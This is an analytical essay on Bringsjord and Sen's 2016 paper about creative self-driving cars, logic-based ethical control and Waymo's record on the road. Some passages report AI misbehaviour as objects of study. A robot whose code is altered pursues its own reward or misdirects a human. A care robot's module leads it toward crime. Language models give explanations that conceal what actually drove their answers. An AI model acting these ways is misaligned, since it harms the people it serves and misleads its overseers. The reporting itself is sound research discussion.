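# Bringsjord and Sen's "On Creative Self-Driving Cars: Hire the Computational Logicians, Fast"

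## The paper, its argument in outline and its reception

*On Creative Self-Driving Cars* is an article by Selmer Bringsjord and Atriya Sen, published in the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* in September 2016. Its subtitle, "Hire the Computational Logicians, Fast", is advice to carmakers. Computational logicians are researchers who build software that represents knowledge as formal statements and draws conclusions from them by explicit rules of inference. Bringsjord and Sen concede in their first sentence that a company can build and deploy self-driving cars without employing any computational logicians, but they think doing so would be "profoundly unwise".

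A self-driving car uses sensors to detect its surroundings and a program to control its steering, braking and acceleration. When Bringsjord and Sen wrote, the dominant way of making AI programs was machine learning, which fits a system to large amounts of data instead of having people write its rules by hand. They hold that nobody can prudently build the cars they have in mind that way. They also dismiss the standard ethical question about such cars, which is whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. They see a serious problem instead in the fact that a car that always did the most good would keep finding actions that did more good than driving its passenger.

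### Publication and authors

The article began as a lecture that Bringsjord gave on 26 November 2015 at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Vienna, where Robert Trappl was the host. In the abstract of the lecture, which had the same main title, Bringsjord (2015) observes that few people associate driving with creativity, but calls it fallacious to infer from this that self-driving cars need none. He promises real examples of creative human driving and first steps toward engineering a car that could do the same. The abstract does not mention ethics or hiring logicians, though the article's acknowledgments describe the lecture as a less developed version of the same case.

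The finished article came out on 13 September 2016, in volume 30, issue 8 of the journal. Trappl (2016) introduced the issue in the three-page *Ethical Systems for Self-Driving Cars*. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists four articles after the introduction, of which Bringsjord and Sen's, at 29 pages, is the longest. In the other three, Mark Coeckelbergh wrote on responsibility and the moral experience of using a self-driving car, Jason Millar proposed a tool for evaluating automated ethical decisions, and Noah Goodall argued for moving the debate from trolley problems to risk management.

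Coeckelbergh had also lectured at the Vienna institute, five weeks before Bringsjord, so the issue probably grew partly out of the institute's lectures. In *The Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Coeckelbergh (2015) asked what happens to attention and responsibility when a human and a machine share the driving, and how people on the road can form expectations of a car when they cannot tell whether a human is in control. These questions concern the people in and around the car, while Bringsjord and Sen write almost entirely about the machine.

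Bringsjord is a professor of cognitive science, computer science, philosophy and management at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and directs its AI and reasoning laboratory, the RAIR Lab. Bringsjord earned a doctorate in philosophy at Brown University under Roderick Chisholm, whose work on good acts that go beyond duty is one source of the ethical scheme Bringsjord now proposes for robots. According to Aarhus University's *Selmer Bringsjord*, a conference-page biography from the year of the article, Bringsjord spends considerable time engineering ever-smarter machines but also claims to have deduced, by "armchair" reasoning, that the human mind will forever be superior to them. These positions are compatible, and the article proposes giving cars much less than a human mind, namely the ability to improvise in difficult situations and to reason about obligations.

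Sen often co-wrote papers at the RAIR Lab in those years. The lab's publication list has joint papers by Sen and Bringsjord from 2015 to 2018, on subjects including axiomatic physics, the logic of time travel, robot ethics and robots that pass tests of self-consciousness. Part of the article's argument goes back to 2015, when Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued, in a book edited by Trappl, that the ethical regulation of robots must be built into their operating systems. Bringsjord and Sen move that idea from a medical setting to the road. A US Office of Naval Research grant for studying moral competence in machines supported their work.

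### The ideas behind the argument

Bringsjord and Sen belong to the tradition of logic-based AI, which they call "logicist". An engineer in this tradition writes down the machine's knowledge as declarative statements, and the machine derives its decisions from them by formal reasoning. For example, if a car has the statements that every vehicle must stop at a red light and that the light ahead is red, it can derive that it must stop. Anyone can later read the derivation to find out why it stopped. Someone still has to supply the statements and connect terms like "red light" to the camera's output.

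In machine learning, engineers collect many examples, such as camera images paired with what a human driver did next, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function until its outputs fit the examples. If the training goes well, the car stops at red lights without anyone having written a rule about them, but it does so because of a mass of numbers that no one can read as a sentence. In a footnote, Bringsjord and Sen call these learning techniques "shallow" and contrast them with a student's grasp of the Peano axioms, the standard formal principles of arithmetic. The axioms encode an infinite amount of information in a few symbols, and a person who understands them has learned all of it from hardly any data.

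Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification. The usual alternative is testing. For example, the specification might require that the car never accelerate while it is commanding the brakes. Testers run the program through a thousand or a billion situations and look for a violation. A verifier works from the text of the program and proves that no input could produce one. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so it gives no assurance about a property that nobody thought to write down.

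The remaining two ideas come from moral philosophy. Act utilitarianism is the theory that an act is obligatory if and only if it produces the most overall happiness of all the acts available to the agent at that time. In Bringsjord and Sen's example, a machine can do only one of two things: make a small car move slightly to the right in its lane, which will save one life, or make a large truck do the same, which will save a hundred. If the choice has no other consequences, an act utilitarian must conclude that the machine ought to move the truck, because only consequences matter on this view. Their example of a rival theory is a Kantian one, on which an act is obligatory when it follows from a set of rules that hold whatever the consequences.

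A trolley case is an invented dilemma in which someone must choose which people an unavoidable accident will harm. The name goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Writers on self-driving cars have produced many versions. Bringsjord and Sen mention one in which a car must either hit five pedestrians or collide head-on with a car carrying one person, and another in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet.

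### The Core Argument

Bringsjord and Sen call their reasoning the Core Argument. They address it to Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, but only as an arbitrary stand-in for any carmaker. They list General Motors, Ford, Google, Tesla and BMW among the companies that would have served as well. The device comes from logic, where a conclusion proved about one arbitrarily chosen individual holds for every individual of the same kind, provided the proof uses nothing peculiar to that individual.

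In outline the argument runs as follows.

1. The carmaker wants its self-driving car to be intelligent.
2. Intelligence implies a form of creativity, so the car must be creative.
3. Creativity of that form implies autonomy, so the car must be autonomous.
4. The car will also be powerful, meaning that its actions can bring about great good or great harm.
5. A car with these four properties needs four things that only computational logicians can supply: verified software, transparent software, the ability to justify what it does, and ethical control. The carmaker must therefore hire computational logicians.
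6. If the ethics that controls the car is utilitarian, a fifth problem arises, and solving it again takes logicians.

A car that is intelligent, creative, autonomous and powerful is, in the article's shorthand, an ICAP car (pronounced "eye cap").

For Step 1, Bringsjord and Sen ask whether the carmaker wants an intelligent car and presume, without argument, that the answer is yes. They defend Step 2 at length because they expect many readers to reject it on sight, since no one needs a Mercedes to revolutionise a branch of science as Einstein did. They first state the argument with an unspecified "X-creativity" and then look for a kind of creativity that would make the inference valid. They reject mathematical, musical and literary creativity because a car can be intelligent without proving theorems, composing music or telling stories. They settle on "m-creativity", named after MacGyver, the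 secret agent of an American television series. An m-creative agent improvises a solution by using objects in ways that their designers did not foresee, as Bringsjord once did with a snowbank on an icy hill.

Like step 2, step 3, which moves from creativity to autonomy, is a claim about any artificial agent, not only cars. Step 4 depends on what carmakers want. Bringsjord and Sen imagine Daimler answering that it has no idea what "powerful" means here and merely wants a car that is effective, safe and reliable. They reply that those words presuppose the notions of benefit and harm in their definition of power. They leave open how much benefit or harm makes a car powerful, and admit that this is a gap.

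Step 5 contains the practical conclusion. Bringsjord and Sen treat the first three of the four services it names briefly and concentrate on the fourth, ethical control. By this they mean moral and legal constraints that engineers build into the car's base software so that no module added later can violate them. A car under such control would meet its obligations and never do what is forbidden. On occasion it might even do something supererogatory, meaning morally good but not obligatory, such as a heroic rescue.

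Step 6 is conditional. Bringsjord and Sen expect carmakers and the governments that regulate them to choose utilitarianism first, but they do not recommend it. They warn that this choice will raise the demandingness objection, the old complaint that act utilitarianism requires so much of agents that they could never pursue their own permissible aims. They offer no solution and claim only that nobody will find one without logicians. Bringsjord would prefer to replace utilitarianism with an ethics that draws on Leibniz, but he defers his defence of that view.

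Bringsjord and Sen also leave much else for later work. They believe step 2 could be proved outright, but they give only an example and an informal argument. In one footnote, they describe the whole essay as a prolegomenon and warn formally trained readers that its equations are not fully rigorous. Even so, they make sweeping demands of industry. Companies would have to rewrite operating-system code from scratch, connect it to logic-based ethical software, and stop relying on machine learning to build ICAP cars. In another footnote, they extend the argument from cars to every robot with the four properties.

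### Reception

The article seems to have had little effect on the later debate about self-driving cars, and there appears to be no sustained published reply to it. One later article on the ethics of such cars, in the same journal, lists three other pieces from the 2016 issue in its bibliography (Trappl's introduction and the articles by Coeckelbergh and Goodall), but not Bringsjord and Sen's. It also lists earlier work on the ethics of crashes by Goodall and by the philosopher Patrick Lin, which Bringsjord and Sen had named as examples of worrying about the wrong thing.

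Even Bringsjord did not cite the 2016 article when he returned to self-driving cars in *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2020), a response to the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car. Some of the article's themes did continue at the RAIR Lab, whose list for 2018 includes a chapter Sen co-wrote called "Ethical Operating Systems". It also includes two papers by Bringsjord, Sen and others on "tentacular" AI, a word Bringsjord and Sen had used in 2016 for the demands that a vast network of utilitarian machines would make.

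Bringsjord's research programme has received more attention than this article. In a survey of the field in *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues count a robot from his group among only five demonstrations of ethical robots up to that time. This is evidence that the group could build such a robot when few others had, though it was not a car.

Most of the case against the Core Argument therefore comes from people who were not responding to it. The engineers who train cars from data, and the philosophers and risk analysts who study crashes, were working on other problems, so readers have to infer their disagreement with Bringsjord and Sen step by step from what they built and wrote.

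## Must an intelligent car be creative, autonomous and powerful?

The Core Argument depends most on the inference from intelligence to creativity, since autonomy is supposed to follow from creativity. Bringsjord and Sen accept that they bear the burden of proof for this inference. They start with several kinds of machine creativity that Bringsjord had already studied, and ask of each whether a car could be intelligent without it.

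### Four kinds of creativity a car can do without

The most demanding candidate definition of creativity comes from the Lovelace test, which Bringsjord, David Ferrucci and Paul Bello proposed in 2001. The nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace had objected that computers only do what people program them to do, so any credit for originality belongs to the programmers. To pass the test, a machine must do something remarkable that its engineers find unfathomable, even though they fully understand its algorithms and code. Bringsjord and Sen think a machine can be intelligent without passing this test. They call Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, "undeniably intelligent", yet they doubt that its engineers found its play unfathomable. They make the same point about Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner.

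The argument for requiring mathematical creativity fails for a different reason. Bringsjord had published a purported proof that general intelligence implies it, but the proof assumes an agent that has mastered Peano arithmetic and the theory about it, and so knows, for example, that all of its infinitely many axioms are true. Daimler's engineers have no reason to want a car like that. They don't want musical creativity either. Daimler takes care over its sound systems, but it has no plans for cars that compose music.

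Bringsjord and Sen find literary creativity less far-fetched. On the drive to the airport for the Vienna lecture, Bringsjord's navigation system produced a series of unorthodox routes to avoid congestion. AI researchers have long counted a formal record of events involving agents as a story, and by that loose standard the system was already inventing plots. But this shows only that a car could have literary creativity, and their argument depends on a kind of creativity that an intelligent car must have.

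### The hose, the screwdriver and the snowbank

Bringsjord and Sen focus on m-creativity, MacGyver-like improvisation with objects, which they describe as extreme resourcefulness in very difficult and novel situations. In the first episode of the television series, a heavy steel beam blocks MacGyver's way. He cuts the end off a fire hose, ties a knot in the hose, runs it under the beam and turns on the water. The pressure lifts the beam far enough for him to pivot it clear.

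To show that intelligence requires this ability, Bringsjord and Sen argue for the contrapositive, that an agent in ordinary human surroundings is not intelligent if it is not m-creative. Their test case is a puzzle that the psychologist Sam Glucksberg described in 1968. A simple circuit has a power source, a switch, a lamp and a gap in the wire. The subject gets only one tool, a metal screwdriver with a plastic handle, and is told to tighten the terminals on either side of the switch and then light the lamp. The solution is to lay the screwdriver's metal shaft across the gap.

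Bringsjord and Sen imagine a small humanoid robot whose makers advertise it as intelligent in such surroundings. It knows that current will flow if the loop is unbroken. It tightens the terminals, stares at the circuit and says that it cannot work out how to light the lamp. A single failure would prove little, because even an m-creative agent will miss some solutions. So they suppose that the robot fails every puzzle of this sort, while using objects perfectly well for their intended purposes. They conclude that it is clearly not intelligent.

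Their main driving example comes from Bringsjord's own experience. He started down a steep hill in Troy, New York, in snow and ice, when by his own account he probably should not have been driving, and slid into a snowbank above the kerb. He could not drive down normally or reverse to the top, so about every fifteen feet he steered into the kerb and the snowbank to stop, then turned the wheel left to get moving again. He reached the bottom slowly and safely. Swerving onto a grass median to avoid a crash can also count as m-creativity, but only if the driver exploits a chain of causes that the designers did not anticipate.

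A footnote adds the example of a garage door that jams before it is fully open. Bringsjord tells the car, in plain language, to deflate its tyres so that it can pass underneath. The car should then instantly have a new technique for similar tight spots, without any data on such manoeuvres. In this example the owner improvises, and the car has to understand an instruction and generalise from it. That requires fast learning, which is a good deal less demanding than m-creativity.

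### What the lamp puzzle proves

Deep Blue could not have lit the lamp either, because it could only play chess. Bringsjord and Sen avoid contradicting themselves by restricting their claim to agents that operate where people normally live and face everyday problems. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes intelligence relative to an environment. Deep Blue was intelligent because it coped with chess, so by the same standard a car is intelligent if it copes with roads. The question is then whether coping with roads requires improvising with objects. The lamp puzzle cannot settle that question, and the icy hill is better evidence because it happened on a road. But a more prudent driver would have stayed at home, and a taxi company can keep its cars off icy hills.

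The definition of m-creativity raises a second difficulty. Bringsjord and Sen stipulate that "by definition" the shallow techniques of machine learning cannot produce it. This matters later, when they tell carmakers to stop relying on machine learning for cars of this kind. The lamp puzzle suggests that an intelligent agent in a room full of tools should be able to find new uses for them, but it gives no reason to think that a trained system never could. If the stipulation stands, a trained robot that bridged the gap with the screwdriver would still not be m-creative, and it is hard to see why a carmaker should care about m-creativity. Without the stipulation, the limits of machine learning have to be found by experiment.

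In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) later argued similarly about learning in general. They count a process as learning only if the agent ends up with a true belief and a justification that it can express and others can inspect. In their example, a dinner guest works out from the bubbles, an unfamiliar French label and the grand house that the drink is expensive champagne. By this standard, they say, most of what AI researchers call learning is "nothing of the sort". This may be a good account of knowledge, but a passenger on the icy hill mainly needs the car to get down, which it can do without knowing, in this strict sense, why the snowbank works.

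### Tests of machine improvisation

A year after the article, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) published a definition that leaves the method open in *The MacGyver Test*. They list Bringsjord and Sen's article among earlier attempts to test machines on creativity and novel problems. (Scheutz was also a collaborator on the grant that supported Bringsjord and Sen's article.) They distinguish an agent's world, which contains every state it could perceive and every action it could take, from its subdomain, the part of that world it is currently aware of. A MacGyver problem is a goal that the agent can reach from its starting point within its world but not within its subdomain.

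Suppose a robot has to tighten a screw but the screwdriver is missing. The only tightening action it knows requires a tool made for screws. A coin would do, but the robot doesn't know that coins can turn screws. It must first enlarge its subdomain, which Sarathy and Scheutz allow it to do by observing, examining its own abilities or taking advice. After that, it faces an ordinary planning problem. Sarathy and Scheutz also prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a problem is of this type, since the number of states is finite, but that doing so is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory the algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description, so a stuck agent often cannot practically find out whether a hidden solution exists.

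The icy hill fits this scheme well. Bringsjord learned from his accidental slide that the snowbank would stop the car, which added a new way of braking to the actions he knew about.

Researchers began testing language models on such problems some years later. In *MacGyver*, Tian and colleagues (2023) collected 1,683 written problems that require unconventional uses of everyday objects, and gave them to people and to models of the time such as GPT-4. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) generated about 14,000 household tasks in which a model must choose an object, say which part of it to use and explain how. On average, the ten models tested chose the right object 51% of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The open model Qwen3-32B did best, at 26%, while GPT-5.2, which was stronger at general reasoning, reached 18%.

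These scores probably understate what the models could do. Each task has one correct answer, which GPT-5.2 generated and an automatic check compared with the alternatives, so a model that found another workable solution would get no credit. GPT-5.2 was also the newest OpenAI model in the test, and it is now well behind the best models. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Qian and colleagues told a small model to list its tools, break them into parts and derive possible uses step by step. Its solutions became slightly more feasible but scored worse on creativity. This is only weak evidence against the logicians' idea that improvisation needs explicit reasoning, because prompting a language model is very different from building a logic-based reasoner.

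Training can improve this skill. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), models that work from images often failed to base their ideas on what was in the scene. They became more accurate after training on how objects' properties make certain uses possible.

The closest thing to the robot with the screwdriver is a simulation, *RoboWits*, for which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. In one task, the robot must pinch a bank card that lies flat on the table, and one way is to push the card to the table's edge first. The researchers then altered the original tasks by blocking the obvious solution or adding objects that look useful but are not. In their main test, on ten families of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot without any training on the tasks. It succeeded in 35.0% of attempts at the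 original tasks and 27.7% at the altered ones. The better of two models built for robot control succeeded in 13.4% and 9.3%, even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the bank card task in three of ten attempts. It never built a tower of balls, and it often ignored supporting rings that would have helped.

The samples are small, with ten attempts per original task and five per altered one, and most attempts failed. Still, GPT-6 Astra, a product of statistical learning, sometimes succeeded on tasks chosen because the obvious approach does not work. It also worked from a plain-language instruction, which is part of what Bringsjord wanted from the car at the garage door.

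Much of the remaining difficulty may lie in controlling the robot's movements. When Lin and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-4o, the exact state of every object and let the simulator carry out its actions perfectly, it solved 60.8% of the originals. When a scripted controller carried out its plans, it solved only 7.0%. A car has far fewer movements to control than a pair of arms, so a good idea may be more useful in driving.

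### Driverless cars in unfamiliar situations

By 2026 there was also evidence from cars in service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities, 15 according to the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The article reports that the cars keep meeting situations for which they have no scripted response. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, the car generally stops and sends a question to a remote employee, who answers it while the car continues to do the driving. In Sarathy and Scheutz's terms, the car enlarges its subdomain by taking advice.

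On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for a reply before crossing. At about 5 pm requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later city hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 pm.

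Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Some of these had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the retrievals at 63 or more, and reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to count stops as cars.)

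This was hardly a MacGyver problem, because the cars already had the right rule and had been using it all day. In a report by Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo responded by supplying the missing fact. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars need not send a request at each dark light. Bringsjord and Sen could fairly reply that a human driver who has passed ten dark signals infers that the power is out and is not puzzled by the eleventh. That supports the case for reasoning, but the inference does not require any unusual use of objects.

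Asking for advice has its own risks. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot get advice. The advice may also be wrong. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found that the following month a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent the query, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Stopping was correct, but a remote agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no collision, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

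The flood of 18 November 2026 comes nearer to what Bringsjord and Sen had in mind. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on San Francisco's Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several others got stuck elsewhere and that the company paused its service in the city. Rules and caution were not enough that morning. Even so, the Oak Street car probably needed to judge how to get past the water, which is more ordinary than using a snowbank as a brake.

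These incidents support a weaker version of the inference from intelligence to creativity. A large fleet will regularly meet situations its designers did not plan for, and stopping to wait for help can itself do harm. None of the incidents clearly called for m-creativity as the article defines it.

### From creativity to autonomy

Bringsjord and Sen give three reasons why an m-creative car must be autonomous. The first is that its designers could not have specifically anticipated an improvised solution, although they can understand it afterwards. An m-creative car therefore goes some way towards passing the Lovelace test, which gives it "a kind of minimal autonomy". But Deep Blue's engineers could not have listed its moves in advance either, and software faults surprise engineers all the time. The designers' failure to foresee what a machine does is poor evidence that the machine governs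 itself.

Their next reason draws on a traditional idea of freedom, that an agent acts autonomously if it could have done something else. An innovation is not a foregone conclusion, they argue, so the innovating car could have done otherwise. This confuses whether anyone could predict the act with whether the car had a real alternative. A deterministic program given the same inputs in the same state will always act the same way, even if no one could have predicted what it would do. Bringsjord and Sen themselves define an artificial agent as a function from what it perceives to what it does, and a function has exactly one output for each input.

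Finally, Bringsjord and Sen propose to measure autonomy without saying what it is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a typical run of a million coin tosses can't be printed by a program much shorter than the run itself. They write down a car's behaviour up to some moment as a string and define the car's degree of autonomy as the complexity of that string. Monotonous motorway driving, which they call "zombie" driving, then scores low, and they say that an m-creative car will score higher and higher as time passes.

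The measure does not do what they want. If a car runs a fixed program without any input, one needs only the program and the number *t* to reproduce its first *t* actions, so their complexity is at most the length of the program plus a term of order log *t*. A car that acts ten times a second for a year performs about 315 million actions, a number that takes only 29 bits to write. Any substantial further growth has to come from outside, through the sensors. The same program would therefore count as more autonomous in a busy city than on an empty road. Measuring the complexity of the behaviour given a complete record of the inputs would remove this effect, but it would also remove the steady growth, because for a fixed program that quantity never exceeds the program's length by more than a constant.

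A car that steered by coin tosses would almost certainly score close to the maximum, because there are too few short programs to describe most long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Bringsjord's descent of the icy hill, the article's best example of m-creativity on the road, would get a low score because it was a short loop of three or four actions repeated to the bottom.

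The damage to the Core Argument is limited, because a driverless car is already autonomous in the everyday sense that nobody directs it from moment to moment. Bringsjord and Sen reject that usage as too loose, and say that a merely driverless car is not autonomous at all on the could-have-done-otherwise view. But a car that is autonomous only in the everyday sense still raises the question of how to control it.

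### Power

Bringsjord and Sen define power by adding a function to their account of an agent. The function assigns each action a whole number for the good or harm it does. An agent is powerful if, over its lifetime, it will often be in situations where the possible gain or loss is very large.

The lack of a stated threshold makes little practical difference for harm. A car in traffic can usually kill someone with one turn of the wheel, which meets almost any sensible threshold. Great gains are harder to find in ordinary driving, unless preventing a crash counts as one. The definition also doesn't require intelligence, creativity or autonomy in any demanding sense. A driverless car that couldn't solve Glucksberg's lamp problem would still be powerful, and its maker would still need a way to control it.

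## Can only logic keep such a car under control?

Bringsjord and Sen introduce their answer with a robot cook that can make a fine dinner from ingredients that weren't bought for a recipe. It works without direction from the household and can start a fire. They think its maker would clearly want the four services of the Core Argument (verification, transparency, justification and ethical control), and they say the same of carmakers.

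### The reasons for the four services

The case for formal verification is that a car may pass any number of tests and still behave badly in conditions that nobody tried. Bringsjord and Sen add that formal verification requires formal logic, which is more or less true by definition. It doesn't follow that a carmaker needs a proof. Nobody has formally verified a human driver, and a car's measured failure rate may be low enough to accept.

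Bringsjord and Sen object that trained systems are black boxes, so after a destructive act nobody can see exactly why the car did it. They admit in a footnote that some learning methods produce readable formulae, but they call these "painfully inexpressive", unable to state even basic facts about what people have in mind.

The car should also be able to justify its actions in English or German. Bringsjord and Sen don't want it to recite a formal proof, because most people couldn't follow one. Their example is the first crash that Google's self-driving car caused, in early 2016. A Lexus preparing to turn right in Mountain View stopped at sandbags around a storm drain, then crashed as it moved around them. The regulator had to rely on Google's employees for an explanation, whereas a novice human driver could have given one on the spot.

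Bringsjord and Sen infer from this that the underlying technology must be logic-based, and they cite a textbook from 2000 as evidence that a machine needs logic to generate substantive arguments. That evidence is out of date, because language models now routinely write arguments, and some driving models do too. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, writes out its reasoning along with the path it plans.

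It is much less clear that such words describe the computation that chose the path. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old and weren't driving cars, but the same doubt applies to a car. Even if the stated reason fits the manoeuvre, something unstated may have produced both. A better test would be to alter the written reason and see whether the path changes.

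Logicians have an advantage here, because in their systems the derivation itself produces the decision. Translating that derivation into plain language can still mislead. Bringsjord and Sen themselves cite work in which a machine used a logic of human reasoning to compose deceptive arguments.

Bringsjord and Sen begin their argument about ethics with the claim that Socrates, Kant and Mill all reasoned over declarative statements. They argue that anyone who wants a computer to apply a theory like Mill's must state it exactly, with variables for agents, actions and times and a symbol for "obligatory". It is plausible that stating a theory exactly requires this. But engineers could use the exact statement in the laboratory to score a trained car's behaviour, without having the car derive anything from it on the road.

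### Rules in the operating system

Bringsjord and Sen want the ethical rules in the operating system because people can remove add-ons. In their story, a car has a module that forbids combining excessive speed with reckless lane changes. A police force wants the car for chases, so some of its IT staff remove the module. The car then finds that it can bring about something very good by improvising a plan that involves extreme speed and very risky lane changes. Nothing now forbids the plan, so the car carries it out. If the engineers had put the prohibition in the operating system, no module that contradicted it could have run.

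Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) had developed the idea in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* with a story about care robots in 2084. A health company buys a "deep-empathy" module called COLT for robots that look after dying patients. One patient with leukaemia has a six-year-old daughter who will probably end up on the streets. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family, and COLT instructs it to do the same.

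Their remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and its higher-level modules. This layer must approve every action. Each module comes with lists of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a description of its knowledge and abilities. The module may work in any way, including by neural networks or "even by throwing darts at a wall". So the 2015 scheme allows trained components if someone can describe them accurately in logic, which is hard to do for a large neural network.

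A worked example reduces the story to a few statements:

- COLT makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs.
- An information-gathering module reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no other legal activity open to it.
- The robot's general knowledge is that taking care of someone who needs money means giving them money, that it must have money to give it, that it can have money only by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity, and that selling drugs is illegal.
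- The designers have forbidden illegal acts.

To do what COLT requires, the robot must give the patient money, so it must have money. Because it has no legal way to get any, it must sell drugs, which the designers have forbidden. Checking COLT or the information module separately misses this problem, because COLT contains nothing about money and the information module contains only facts, with no obligation or prohibition for them to conflict with. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the combined statements to SNARK, an automated theorem prover, it derived a contradiction.

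The system must then resolve the contradiction. It could reject a newly installed module or repair the set of statements. One measure Bringsjord and Sen suggest for the best repair is the fewest changes. By that measure, deleting the ban on illegal acts is as good as deleting COLT's obligation, since each is a single change. The substrate would need a ranking of which statements may be changed or removed, and a consistency check can't provide one.

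Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged several obstacles. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. An operating system with ethics in it would be harder to verify than one without, and "exceedingly few individuals on Earth" had the training for such work. A year later, Bringsjord and Sen told carmakers that the field was mature enough to provide ethical control. That may have been true in a laboratory, but they were also asking the industry to rewrite its operating-system code from scratch.

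Putting the rules deeper in the software also leaves open who controls the deepest layer. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot had the answer. It predicted where the "human" was heading, scored five possible actions by their likely result for the human, and pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one. The experimenters then changed one line of code so that the score counted the robot's own result, and the robot took the reward for itself. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's result, the robot directed the human to the wrong button.

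Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that only regulation backed by law can prevent such misuse. An ethical substrate would stop a police IT department from deleting a module, but whoever writes the operating system could still change the sign, so the police force might ask the manufacturer for a special version.

Bringsjord and Sen report two demonstrations in which a toy self-driving car is about to run over Bert, the *Sesame Street* puppet. In one, a robot dives from a table to block the car and sacrifices itself, a heroic act that goes beyond its duty. In the other, a second self-driving car meets an obligation by bumping the first car off course. The bump breaks an ordinary driving rule, and Bringsjord and Sen use it to show that ethical control need not make a car inflexible. They urge carmakers to adopt only the obligatory kind of behavior, not the heroic kind.

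These scenes are staged, and Bringsjord and Sen give no success rates. They also describe the car that threatens Bert as one of their intelligent, creative, autonomous and powerful cars. Evidently every car needs the ethical control, or the cars that have it must keep rescuing people from those that don't.

### The record of cars on the road

People who train cars from data can defend their approach without claiming to understand every decision the car makes. They can argue that traffic contains more situations than anyone could write down, that a system trained on a lot of driving will handle more of them than a rulebook would, and that simulation lets engineers test dangerous cases without hurting anyone. The public cares most about how often people get hurt, and crash reports can show that even if nobody can explain how the car reasons.

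By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about three crashes instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator. For the human rate, it uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo says these figures do not establish that a car is safe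 enough. It judges that before release, by comparing test results with its safety requirements and setting out the evidence in a document called a safety case.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller reduction. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and counted the remaining crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco the rate was only 35% lower, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy neighbourhoods may explain some of the gap.

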